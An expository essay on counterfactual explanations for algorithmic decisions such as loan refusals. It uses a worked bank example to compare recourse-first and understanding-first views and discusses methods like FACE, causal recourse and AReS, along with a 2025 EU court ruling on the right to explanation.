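# Interpretable counterfactual explanations and whether people trust and adopt automated decisions

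## What a counterfactual explanation tells the person it is about

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's inputs would have had to differ for its decision to change. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such models to decide on loans, job applications and benefits, and people who are refused usually want to know why. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to answer them. In their standard example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got it if her income had been £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same.

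A company can give a counterfactual explanation without disclosing how its model works, which it may want to keep secret and which few applicants could follow anyway. Wachter and colleagues also held that public acceptance of algorithmic decisions depends on trust, and they offered counterfactuals as a way to build it. Most later designers have focused on suggesting changes that a person could make. Far fewer have checked whether people understand these explanations, or whether understanding makes them trust a decision and go along with it. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method included any evaluation with users.

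### From an application to a decision

A bank's decision model takes a list of features, the recorded facts about an applicant, and returns a score. The bank approves applications whose score reaches a threshold. We write *x* for the applicant's features and *h*(*x*) for the decision.

Suppose a bank's model starts everyone at 395 points. It adds half a point for each $1,000 of annual income, subtracts one and a half points for each $1,000 of debt, and subtracts five points for each year of age. The threshold is 100. A 65-year-old who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000 scores 395 + 25 − 30 − 325 = 65, and the bank refuses the loan. Two altered versions of the application would each have scored exactly 100:

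- Explanation A: the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant been 58.
- Explanation B: the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned $10,000 more and owed $20,000 less.

The numbers are illustrative, and the case is adapted from *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024). In the original, a 65-year-old could be told either that being five to ten years younger would have secured the loan, or that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have. *Explanation Hacking* stipulates that age weighed most in the decision, and it does here too. Moving across the full 60-year age range shifts the score by 300 points, compared with 75 for the full range of debt and 50 for the full range of income.

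This rule is short enough to explain without a special method, but real models are not. Wachter and colleagues trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even it had 941 adjustable weights. People can't read the reasons for a prediction off that many weights, so they usually feed altered applications into the model and see which ones get a different result.

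### Searching for the nearest different decision

There are endless altered applications that would succeed. (A 30-year-old millionaire would have got the loan.) The standard search therefore looks for the successful one that differs least from the real one:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Here *x′* is the altered application and *d* measures its distance from the original. An explanation is valid if it meets the condition on the right, which requires the model to decide differently.

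Wachter and colleagues searched for the *x′* that minimized the sum of the distance *d* and a penalty for missing the desired score. They gradually increased the weight on the penalty until the altered application's score was close enough to the target. Different random starting points often produced different answers, which they considered useful because an applicant may want several explanations to choose from.

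Everything then depends on how the designer measures distance. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, use the two most basic measures. For each numerical feature *i* they divide the change by the range *M* over which that feature can vary, so that years and dollars end up on the same scale from 0 to 1:

$$\delta_i = \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{M_i}$$

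For a categorical feature, such as renting or owning a home, δ is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\delta_i \neq 0], \qquad \text{proximity} = \sum_i \delta_i$$

Sparsity is the number of features that change, and proximity is the total size of the changes. A lower number means a sparser or closer explanation, so the names are slightly misleading.

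| Feature | Applicant | Range | Change in A | Scaled | Change in B | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 | 60 years | −7 years | 0.12 | none | 0 |
| Income | $50,000 | $100,000 | none | 0 | +$10,000 | 0.10 |
| Debt | $20,000 | $50,000 | none | 0 | −$20,000 | 0.40 |
| Sparsity | | | 1 | | 2 | |
| Proximity | | | 0.12 | | 0.50 | |

Explanation A comes out ahead on both measures, and a search with no further instructions would return it.

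That result depends on the range of ages among the bank's applicants. If they were all between 55 and 67, the range would be 12 years, A would have a proximity of 0.58, and B would be the closer of the two, even though the applicant and the model were the same. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with their law students. When they measured distance without rescaling, the search mostly changed the grade average, because its numbers are small, and produced impossible averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. They preferred to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people.

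Designers minimise the number and size of changes in a counterfactual explanation, on the theory that people find fewer changes easier to grasp and smaller ones easier to make. These measures only loosely match what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd workers in which the explanation people preferred matched the one that proximity would select in 63.81% of cases.

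Where a language model makes the decision, one can ask the model itself for a counterfactual instead of searching for one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this with seven models on data small enough to check every possible input. When they asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3, explaining what would lift a house above $1.5 million, gave the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and on the income data the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on text and found that the share of valid answers rose by about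 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding the smallest change. Invalid answers are easy to catch by running the altered application through the model before sending anyone the explanation.

### Plausible, feasible, actionable

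Explanation A is valid, sparse and close, but the applicant cannot act on it. Validity, sparsity, closeness and actionability are different properties, and the literature often conflates them.

A counterfactual explanation is plausible if a person with the altered profile could exist. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives an implausible example that begins "Had you been 200 years old". Searches that treat features as independent can also produce subtler errors, such as a patient who gains weight while their body mass index falls. Explanation A is plausible because many 58-year-olds earn $50,000 and owe $20,000.

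A counterfactual explanation is feasible if the person it is about could realistically make the change it describes. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is denied a US visa. Students from other countries with similar records do get visas, so the same profile with a different country of birth is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born.

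An explanation is actionable if it tells the person something they can do to bring the change about, which is a stricter requirement than feasibility. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. "Your credit score would have had to be 40 points higher" may describe a feasible change without telling the person where to start. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) notes that a counterfactual describes a different state but does not necessarily show how to reach it. Directive explanations try to show how by recommending specific actions.

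The bank gets Explanation B by adding a rule to the search that age may not go down. This excludes A, so the nearest approved application is now one in which the applicant has cleared the whole debt and earns $10,000 more. If the applicant can find the money, B offers recourse, which is a set of actions a person could take to get a better decision from the same model. B is more actionable than A, but it is not a plan.

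Designers mostly check these properties with computed scores, which don't require anyone to read an explanation. *FCx* (2026) presents an algorithm for feasible counterfactuals and scores feasibility as the percentage of counterfactuals that satisfy a set of logical constraints. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for comparing methods, scores validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It measures plausibility by how likely the altered profile is under a statistical model of the data.

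### The real reason and a readable one

Interpretability is how well a reader can grasp from an explanation why the decision was made and what would happen in other cases. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish two parts of it, accuracy and legibility. An explanation is accurate if it gives the factors on which the decision mainly depended. It is legible if the person reading it can understand it, which depends on what that person already knows. A printout of 941 weights would be accurate but useless to almost everyone. Explanation B is easy to read but omits the main reason. Explanation A is both accurate and easy to read.

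The nearest counterfactual does not always give the main reason. Counterfactual A is nearest in the example partly because of how the bank scaled age, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh have to stipulate separately that age weighed most and that the age counterfactual was closest. Sparsity is an equally rough guide to how easy an explanation is to understand. Wachter and colleagues valued sparsity on the grounds that an explanation with few changes is easier to communicate and understand, but Karimi and colleagues note that researchers do not generally accept this link.

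The omission in B matters in practice. Suppose the applicant takes two years to pay off the debt and find better-paid work, then reapplies. The applicant is now 67, has lost another ten points, and scores 90, so the bank refuses again. Explanation B was true on the day of the first decision and would have stayed true if the applicant were still 65. Karimi and colleagues point out that recommendations commonly rest on the assumption that circumstances stay the same between the refusal and the new application. Someone who had also seen Explanation A could have foreseen the risk of a second refusal.

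### Understanding, contesting, changing

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explanations: to help the person understand why the decision was reached, to provide grounds to contest it, and to show what could change to get a better result in future. They thought counterfactuals could serve all three. In the loan example, however, A serves the first aim and B serves the third. Writers on the subject disagree about which of these two aims should take priority when one explanation cannot serve both.

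The second aim gets less attention, and Explanation A serves it better than Explanation B. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a credit scoring system to take age into account but requires it to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. An American applicant who received Explanation A would have good grounds for a complaint, because the same application would have succeeded if they had been 58. Explanation B would give no hint of this.

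Wachter and colleagues found a case like this in their results. For the two black students in their sample of law students, the search returned explanations that changed the student's race to white along with the entrance exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. They warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because any one counterfactual covers only some of the facts the decision depends on. The same applies to B and age.

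### Points, regions and reason codes

Explanations A and B are both point explanations, which give a single set of values that would change the decision. A region (or interval) explanation gives a range for each feature. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an income of exactly $1,000 and an income anywhere between $1,000 and $1,500. For the 65-year-old, a region explanation could give an income between $75,000 and $100,000 with a debt between zero and $5,000. Every combination within those limits scores at least 100.

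An applicant can learn more from a region than from a single point. The region shows, for example, that an income of $80,000 would make up for $3,000 of remaining debt, which the applicant could not tell from B alone. However, the region's minimum income is $75,000, because it has to hold for someone who still owes $5,000, whereas B required only $60,000 from someone with no debt. VanNostrand and colleagues also caution that some methods produce regions without guaranteeing that every point inside them would win approval, so a person could follow the explanation and be refused again.

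According to the CFPB's official commentary, US lenders that turn down an application must already disclose the principal reasons, though no rule fixes how many. Reason codes are a short list of the features that counted most in a decision. They don't include how much each feature would need to change, so the applicant has no figure to aim for. In the example, the list might be "age, debt", which includes the main reason that B leaves out.

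### The affected person, and what trust means for them

The 65-year-old is an affected person, meaning someone a decision is about. Many studies of explanations instead look at people who receive a model's advice and then make their own decision, as a doctor or a loan officer might. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help and, in the last part of the experiment, to choose between the model's estimate and their own. VanNostrand and colleagues asked 252 people to take the position of loan applicants, for whom the model had already decided. Because people who receive advice can ignore it and applicants can't ignore a decision, evidence from one group should be applied to the other only with care.

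Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system in the belief that it will treat their case properly. Reliance is observed behaviour, such as following a model's advice or letting it decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines them similarly, with trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. Researchers often treat reliance as evidence of trust, and Röber and colleagues call it "demonstrated trust". But a person may have to rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people who use AI advice. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because of the social barriers to approaching an expert.

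For affected people, the more useful term is uptake, which covers whether they accept an automated decision, act on its explanation, reapply, or choose the automated process again when they have a choice. Researchers measure trust and uptake with rating scales and observed behaviour, and neither measure can safely replace the other. The applicant in the example might pay off the debt and reapply because no other bank will lend to them, even though they think the bank's model is a disgrace. Another applicant might find Explanation B fair and considerate but do nothing because they don't have $20,000.

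More trust is also not always better. Warranted trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is. If Explanation B improves the applicant's opinion of a model that deducted 325 points for age, the applicant's trust has risen for a reason unrelated to how the model treated the case.

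## The view that a workable path to a better outcome comes first

Some people think the bank should send the 65-year-old applicant Explanation B rather than Explanation A, simply because the applicant can act on B. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this the recourse-first view and define it as the claim that feasible and actionable explanations are ethically preferable to other kinds. They reject it, but they describe it as the growing trend in research on counterfactuals.

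### Being able to plan

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue for this view in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. They imagine someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the whole plan fails, and the person can make a new one only if they know what it would take to get a different answer. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the ability to pursue linked goals over years "temporally extended agency" and consider it an essential part of a good life.

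Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think that knowing one could get bad decisions reversed in general matters more than getting one decision reversed. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they compare recourse to friendship. A friend would still take your side if your circumstances changed, and knowing this lets you relax. Recourse similarly gives people peace of mind and "warrant for trust". They also offer a Kantian version of the argument, in which human dignity depends on choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life, and people can't do either without knowing how the rules apply to them.

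People who hold this view worry most about those with little to fall back on. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licence the state had suspended said they lost their jobs, and 45% of those said they could not find another.

On this argument, people with recourse have reason to trust the system because they can get a decision changed, so a notice that only sounds helpful gives them no reason to trust it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also want notices to cover mistakes in the data. If the applicant had already paid off the $20,000, the notice should include instructions for appealing. Otherwise, it should include a deadline for making the changes and reapplying.

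Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe another attraction of the view, which is that a designer can fit recourse to each person's preferences. People could say which changes they are willing to make and get a plan that uses only those. They might then find the decision fair, feel more in control, and trust the system more. (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry that the same flexibility lets companies pick whichever explanation suits them.)

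### A route through real cases

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that searching for the nearest counterfactual can produce harmful advice. A severely disabled applicant for life insurance might be told to do more sport, or a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. Poyiadzi and colleagues call such advice impractical and sometimes offensive, and say that setting people unachievable goals can make them lose trust in a system, though they don't test this claim.

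Their method, also called FACE, looks for a series of small steps through profiles that resemble real cases. A bank could apply it to its past applicants as follows:

1. Link each past applicant to others who differ only slightly, and leave out impossible links, such as one that makes a person younger.
2. Give each link a cost, which is higher if the two profiles are far apart or if few people have profiles like them.
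3. Pick out the acceptable destinations. These are profiles that the model would approve with some confidence and that are common enough in the data.
4. Find the cheapest route from the refused applicant to any of these destinations, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

In one version of the method, the cost of the link between applicants *i* and *j* is

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot d(x_i, x_j)$$

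Here *d* is the distance between them and *p̂* estimates how common profiles are at the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithm makes links through sparsely populated regions count as longer.

Suppose few of the bank's older applicants have paid off all their debts, but many earn more than our applicant and still owe a little. The search now has an alternative to B, Explanation C, in which the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned $75,000 and owed $5,000. B and C both score exactly 100 at age 65. The densities below are invented, and the example ignores the confidence requirement in step 3.

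| | Route to B | Route to C |
|---|---|---|
| First stop | earns $50,000, owes $12,000 | earns $60,000, owes $16,000 |
| Second stop | earns $52,000, owes $4,000 | earns $68,000, owes $10,000 |
| Destination | earns $60,000, owes nothing | earns $75,000, owes $5,000 |
| Total distance | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Density along the route | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.50 × 3.00 = 1.50 | 0.55 × 0.69 = 0.38 |

B is closer, but FACE would return C because the route to it is much easier. The confidence requirement would put the destination further past the threshold. Poyiadzi and colleagues want this margin because a borrower whom the model only just approves may default on the loan.

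The applicant can also delete links. Someone who won't consider a divorce, for example, can remove every step that involves one.

C is not obviously better advice. A 65-year-old may find it very hard to earn $25,000 more, no matter how many other people earn that much. The records contain people at each stop on the route, but they don't show that anyone ever moved from one stop to the next. *Follow the Herd* (2026) tries to fix this by learning from how people move between states, and treats the changes people are most likely to make as the easiest. This method still favours whatever most people do, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that relying on how hard changes are for a typical person can disadvantage minorities and outliers.

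Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data points and on images of handwritten digits, where it found a smooth path from a zero to an eight. They did not test it with anyone who had been subject to a real decision.

### From advice to trust to action

Together, these arguments imply that feasible advice gives people a sense of control, that this sense of control makes them trust the system, and that trust leads them to act on the advice.

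Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue well for part of the first link. A person who knows a workable route to a loan can plan, and so has more control than someone who doesn't. Whether that person also feels more in control is a psychological question. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assume the answer is yes, but someone who learns that they need to find $20,000 might feel quite helpless.

The link from control to trust has a similar gap. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano show that people with recourse have a good reason to trust the system, but people with good reason to trust a system don't always do so. Later designers tend to assume that control leads to trust. For example, Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, write that ignoring what users can't change undermines trust in AI, but they test their method with randomly generated preferences and don't measure trust.

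Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that it makes no sense to train for a certificate unless you trust that the training will earn you one. This shows that planning requires some trust, but not that trust is enough for people to act. People with no other lender may also act without trust.

This chain leaves out understanding, which some writers on recourse include. Karimi and colleagues hold that people have recourse only if they can understand an unfavourable decision and act to change it, so the applicant should learn both why the bank refused the loan and how to get one in future. Someone who holds the recourse-first view can agree and still choose to explain how to get a loan when a notice has room for only one of the two.

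### The bank does not know what a change costs

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that lenders can give workable advice. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing jobs. Suppose an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant should wait. If they need the money now and have a better job offer, they should take the offer. The bank can't tell from its data which situation an applicant is in.

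A change can also affect parts of life that have nothing to do with the loan. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone about to move to a job with better health insurance, who would be foolish to stay in their current job just because a lender rewards long employment.

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking applicants to mark the features they cannot change and rank the rest by difficulty before the search for a counterfactual starts. The search then leaves the marked features unchanged and applies a larger penalty to changes in features ranked as more difficult.

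This can leave people with no plan. If our 65-year-old rules out earning more, even paying off the whole debt brings the score only to 95. Budde and colleagues measured how often this happens, using simulated preferences and partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They searched for plans that would both succeed and lead to a realistic profile.

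| Features the applicant can change | Share of refused applicants with a successful plan |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster method that treated realism as a preference found successful plans for 99% of the people who could change two features. But only 48% of the resulting profiles passed the study's plausibility test, which required each profile to be at least as likely as the person's original one.

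Rankings alone had a milder effect. The thorough search still found plans for 96% of people, but 39% to 49% of them got a plan that included the change they had ranked as hardest, compared with 61% when the search ignored rankings. Such a plan is useless to someone who ranked that change as hardest because they could not make it at all.

The more strictly a system limits its recommendations to changes people can make, the more often it will have none to offer. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipated this and proposed a cap on how burdensome a recommendation can be. Above the cap, the notice would say that recourse is probably not feasible but still describe the least burdensome option. They think this is better than implying that people who can't follow the advice have only themselves to blame.

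A system could also learn from what people do. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that most methods still use one cost function for everyone and never update it. If a system keeps recommending more education and people keep changing jobs instead, it has probably underestimated how hard education is for them and could raise its estimate.

Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in tailoring advice to applicants. To do it properly, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information invades the privacy of the person the advice is supposed to help. Lawyers also learn private things about their clients, but they have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally don't. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring such a duty for institutions that explain their decisions. Budde and colleagues' approach is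 less intrusive because applicants say which features they can't change but don't have to say why.

### Features change together

Barocas and colleagues use a loan example to show that an explanation can mislead people by leaving out what they should not change. A lender counts both income and length of employment, but tells an applicant only that a higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and the lender refuses them again. Had they stayed and waited for a raise, they might have qualified with less income than the explanation specified, because their length of employment would have grown.

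*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) traces the problem to two assumptions in the standard search: that changing one feature leaves the others alone, and that larger changes always cost more. Causal recourse drops the first assumption. It searches for the cheapest action *A* instead of the nearest profile, and works out the profile that the action would produce:

$$x' = F_A\left(F^{-1}(x)\right)$$

*F* is a set of equations that describe how the features affect one another. The method first runs them backwards to infer the circumstances behind the applicant's current features. It then sets the features the applicant would change directly to their new values and runs the equations forwards to update the rest.

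Suppose our applicant puts half of any extra income towards the debt. If they earn $28,000 more, the debt falls by $14,000 and the score reaches 100. A search that treated income and debt as independent would show that they need to earn $70,000 more to reach 100 through income alone.

Karimi and colleagues note that observational data alone isn't enough to work out the equations, or even a diagram of which features affect which. Arefeen and colleagues avoid needing either by keeping the statistical relationship between each pair of features close to the one in the original data. This rules out many odd combinations of feature values, but a correlation between income and length of employment isn't enough to predict what happens to one when a person changes the other.

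### Advice can go out of date

Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant may make every recommended change and then be assessed by a different model when they reapply. The applicant's circumstances change too, as when our 65-year-old returned at 67 and scored 90. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, show in simulations that even causal methods designed to tolerate uncertainty fail more often as trends in the data get stronger. They propose searching for advice that will work on the date the person expects to finish. For our applicant, advice for two years ahead would have to specify an income of $80,000 with no debt, instead of $60,000. Ageing is easy to predict, but the method also needs a usable forecast of everything else that matters, such as wages and inflation.

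When people act on the advice, they can also change the model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for software jobs and favours people with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It advises those it rejects to get the degree or post more code. The degree remains a good sign of skill because people learn something by getting it, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with automated tools and stops being a sign of skill once enough people fake it. The retrained model then stops using it, and the people who followed that advice get rejected again. König and colleagues recommend advising people only to change things that would make them better qualified. In their experiments, such advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while standard counterfactuals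 and ordinary causal recourse often did not.

A simple legal remedy would also help. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would either let the promise carry an expiry date or judge returning applicants by the more lenient of the old and new rules. This would give applicants a much firmer reason for trust than any improvement in the search, but the lender would bear the cost. A company that had promised interviews in return for GitHub activity would have to interview everyone who faked it. Keeping its promises would be less expensive if it followed König and colleagues' recommendation, because returning applicants would be better qualified.

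## The view that understanding the decision comes first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh defend an understanding-first view, on which explanations that help people understand a decision are ethically preferable to those that offer recourse. A bank could send Explanation B to the 65-year-old and keep every promise it made about that explanation without mentioning age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think such a notice would fail the applicant. They don't object to useful advice, but they think someone who asks why the bank turned them down should be told why.

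### Advice from the landlord

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make their case with an example unrelated to AI. A fire spreads quickly through an apartment building and leaves several flats uninhabitable. The fire chief tells the landlord that the main reason was flammable building material that broke the safety regulations. If the tenants asked why the fire spread so fast, an honest landlord would say that it would not have spread so fast in a building that met the regulations, and the tenants could then claim for their losses. A landlord who took the recourse approach would instead say that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls.

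The second answer is absurd because it presents the fire as the tenants' problem to solve, even though it is true and they could follow it in their next flat. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think Explanation B does the same thing less obviously. It presents the refusal as something for the applicant to fix and leaves the fairness of the model unquestioned, whereas Explanation A leads people to ask why the bank deducts points for age at all.

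The comparison is weaker where the institution has done nothing wrong. If a bank refuses someone who already owes more than they can repay, advice to reduce the debt rightly makes the applicant responsible, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that there are such cases. But applicants often can't tell whether theirs is one of them, because a notice that contains only advice looks much the same whether the model is fair or not.

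Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also extend the argument to models that are fair by the usual standards. COMPAS scores people who have been arrested on how likely they are to be arrested again. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think that any explanation of a score in terms of the individual deflects attention from causes such as how police patrol particular neighbourhoods, and that a good explanation would include those causes. That may be right, but nobody can learn about policing by feeding altered profiles into a model. They concede that explanations covering these causes would need extensive data about society.

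### Thousands of true explanations

Their second objection is that a designer has too many explanations to choose from. A search can find thousands of true counterfactuals for one decision, and a company can pick whichever suits it, including one that hides a bias, or give different people different ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers switch comparisons until a result counts as statistically significant, or stop collecting data as soon as it does.

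Our bank could do this by choosing a scale for age, because B becomes the closer explanation if the range is 12 years instead of 60. A bank that doesn't want to discuss age can use the 12-year range, send the closer explanation, and describe its method accurately to anyone who asks.

Designers can engage in explanation hacking without bad intentions, because tailoring explanations to what applicants want also means searching for a particular kind of answer and discarding the rest. Every method for finding counterfactuals carries this risk, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think recourse makes it worse because designers have to make many debatable assumptions about what people can do.

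Their remedy also comes from the social sciences. Designers would "pre-register" the assumptions and values built into a search so that auditors could inspect them. They would then stick to the registered method even when it produced an explanation the recipient disliked. Our bank would have to commit to a scale for age before it saw any applications. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would also stop people from justifying a model by browsing candidate counterfactuals in an on-screen tool, though they see no harm in using such tools to look for advice.

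Pre-registration would stop the bank from changing its method to suit each case. But the bank could still register the 12-year range for everyone, and an auditor would need some independent idea of the right explanation to object.

### The core of a decision

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh take that idea from the philosophy of understanding. Someone who understands an event can answer important questions about why it happened and what would have happened if things had been different. To do so, they need to grasp its core dependencies, and perhaps some peripheral ones. For example, a ripe apple falls because ripening weakens its stem and the Earth's gravity pulls it down. These are the core dependencies. A full account would also include the moon's pull, but that is peripheral.

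If applicants' incomes run from zero to $100,000 and their debts from zero to $50,000, the bank lends to everyone aged 44 or under, whatever their income and debt, and to nobody aged 70 or over. Income and debt can affect the decision only for applicants aged 45 to 69. An applicant who knew this could answer most of the what-if questions that matter. An applicant who had read only Explanation B would probably think the decision depended mainly on debt.

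Sullivan and Kasirzadeh respond to the objection that B also answers a what-if question and so provides some understanding. By that standard, they reply, the advice about fountain walls helps the tenants understand the fire. If B does count as understanding, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would ask for deep understanding, which requires the core.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't offer a method for finding the core. One of their suggestions is to pool the explanations for many applicants and keep the features that recur. This would work for our bank, since on the 60-year scale the nearest counterfactual changes age for every applicant it refuses. But pooling can miss what was distinctive about one case. The bank would also refuse a 50-year-old who earns $20,000 and owes $45,000, and it would cite age to that applicant too, though most people would say the application failed because of the debt. Sullivan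 and Kasirzadeh accept that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for separating core from peripheral reasons, in which case they would have designers use another.

Designers of recourse forbid changes that nobody could make, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would allow them in explanations and sometimes require them, a consequence of their view that they call counter-intuitive. If a model's developers let it treat applicants as though their ages could fall, then "had you been 58" accurately describes how the model decides, and a search that keeps age from falling can never report it. If the developers built the model to rule out certain impossible changes, the explanation should rule them out too.

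This works better for age than for race. A counterfactual such as "if you had not been Black, your application would have been shortlisted" depends on contested assumptions about what race is and how a model represents it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that their view also has this problem, though they think to a lesser degree.

People may not understand the core even once it is found, so an explanation that aims at understanding may not produce any. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that user studies can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it gives the real reason for the decision.

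### Summaries for people who vet models

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, made an early attempt to build readability into the search itself. Their method, Actionable Recourse Summaries or AReS, produces a short set of rules that describe what whole groups of refused people would have to change. Part of a summary for our bank might look like this:

| Group | If the applicant has | The bank would approve them with |
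|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 to 50 | debt above $30,000 | debt of $30,000 or less |
| Aged 60 to 65 | some debt and an income below $60,000 | no debt and an income of at least $60,000 |

Anyone who fits a row and makes the change would get the loan. The table also shows how much more the bank demands of older applicants, but age is never a recommended change because it appears only in the description of the group. A summary of recourse can therefore reveal a core reason that individual advice leaves out.

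AReS chooses the set of rules *R* that solves

$$\max_R \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lambda_i f_i(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(R) \le \epsilon_1,\; \text{maxwidth}(R) \le \epsilon_2,\; \text{numrsets}(R) \le \epsilon_3$$

The four *f* terms reward advice that rarely fails, covers many of the refused people, changes features that are easy to change, and changes them by small amounts. The weights λ set how much each term counts. The limits on the right enforce interpretability by capping the number of rules, the number of conditions in any one rule, and the number of groups. Rawal and Lakkaraju set these limits at 20, 7 and 10 in their experiments. A set of rules therefore counts as interpretable if it is short enough, even if nobody has read it.

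The advice stopped getting more accurate once a summary had about 10 to 15 rules, a number the researchers think people can manage. On German credit data, the advice worked for 78% of the people refused by a neural network, but for only 40% of those refused by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The other methods tested did worse in both cases.

Rawal and Lakkaraju intended these summaries for people who have to decide whether a model is fit to use, such as a loan manager, and tested them on that task. They gave 21 people recourses from a model that required members of one racial group to change twice as many features as everyone else. Among those who saw AReS summaries, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly. Ten others saw averages of individual explanations; two noticed the bias and none described it correctly. In a follow-up with 36 people, 89% noticed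 a neural network's bias with the summaries, against 44% with the averages, but for a simpler statistical model people noticed it equally often with either format.

The first comparison gave AReS an advantage, because the biased model was a set of rules in the AReS format. All the models were biased, so the studies can't show whether summaries also lead people to see bias where there is none.

### What European law requires

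In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must tell a person it has scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

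The Court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A company owes this explanation even when its model is complex, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether it would be sufficient.

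However, the Court did not approve every counterfactual. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that they must also understand how the company used those data. Explanation B would probably fall short on its own because it doesn't show that the bank took age into account. Explanations A and B together would come much closer.

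The judgment also deals with the secrecy that made counterfactuals attractive to companies. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria had a rule that normally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

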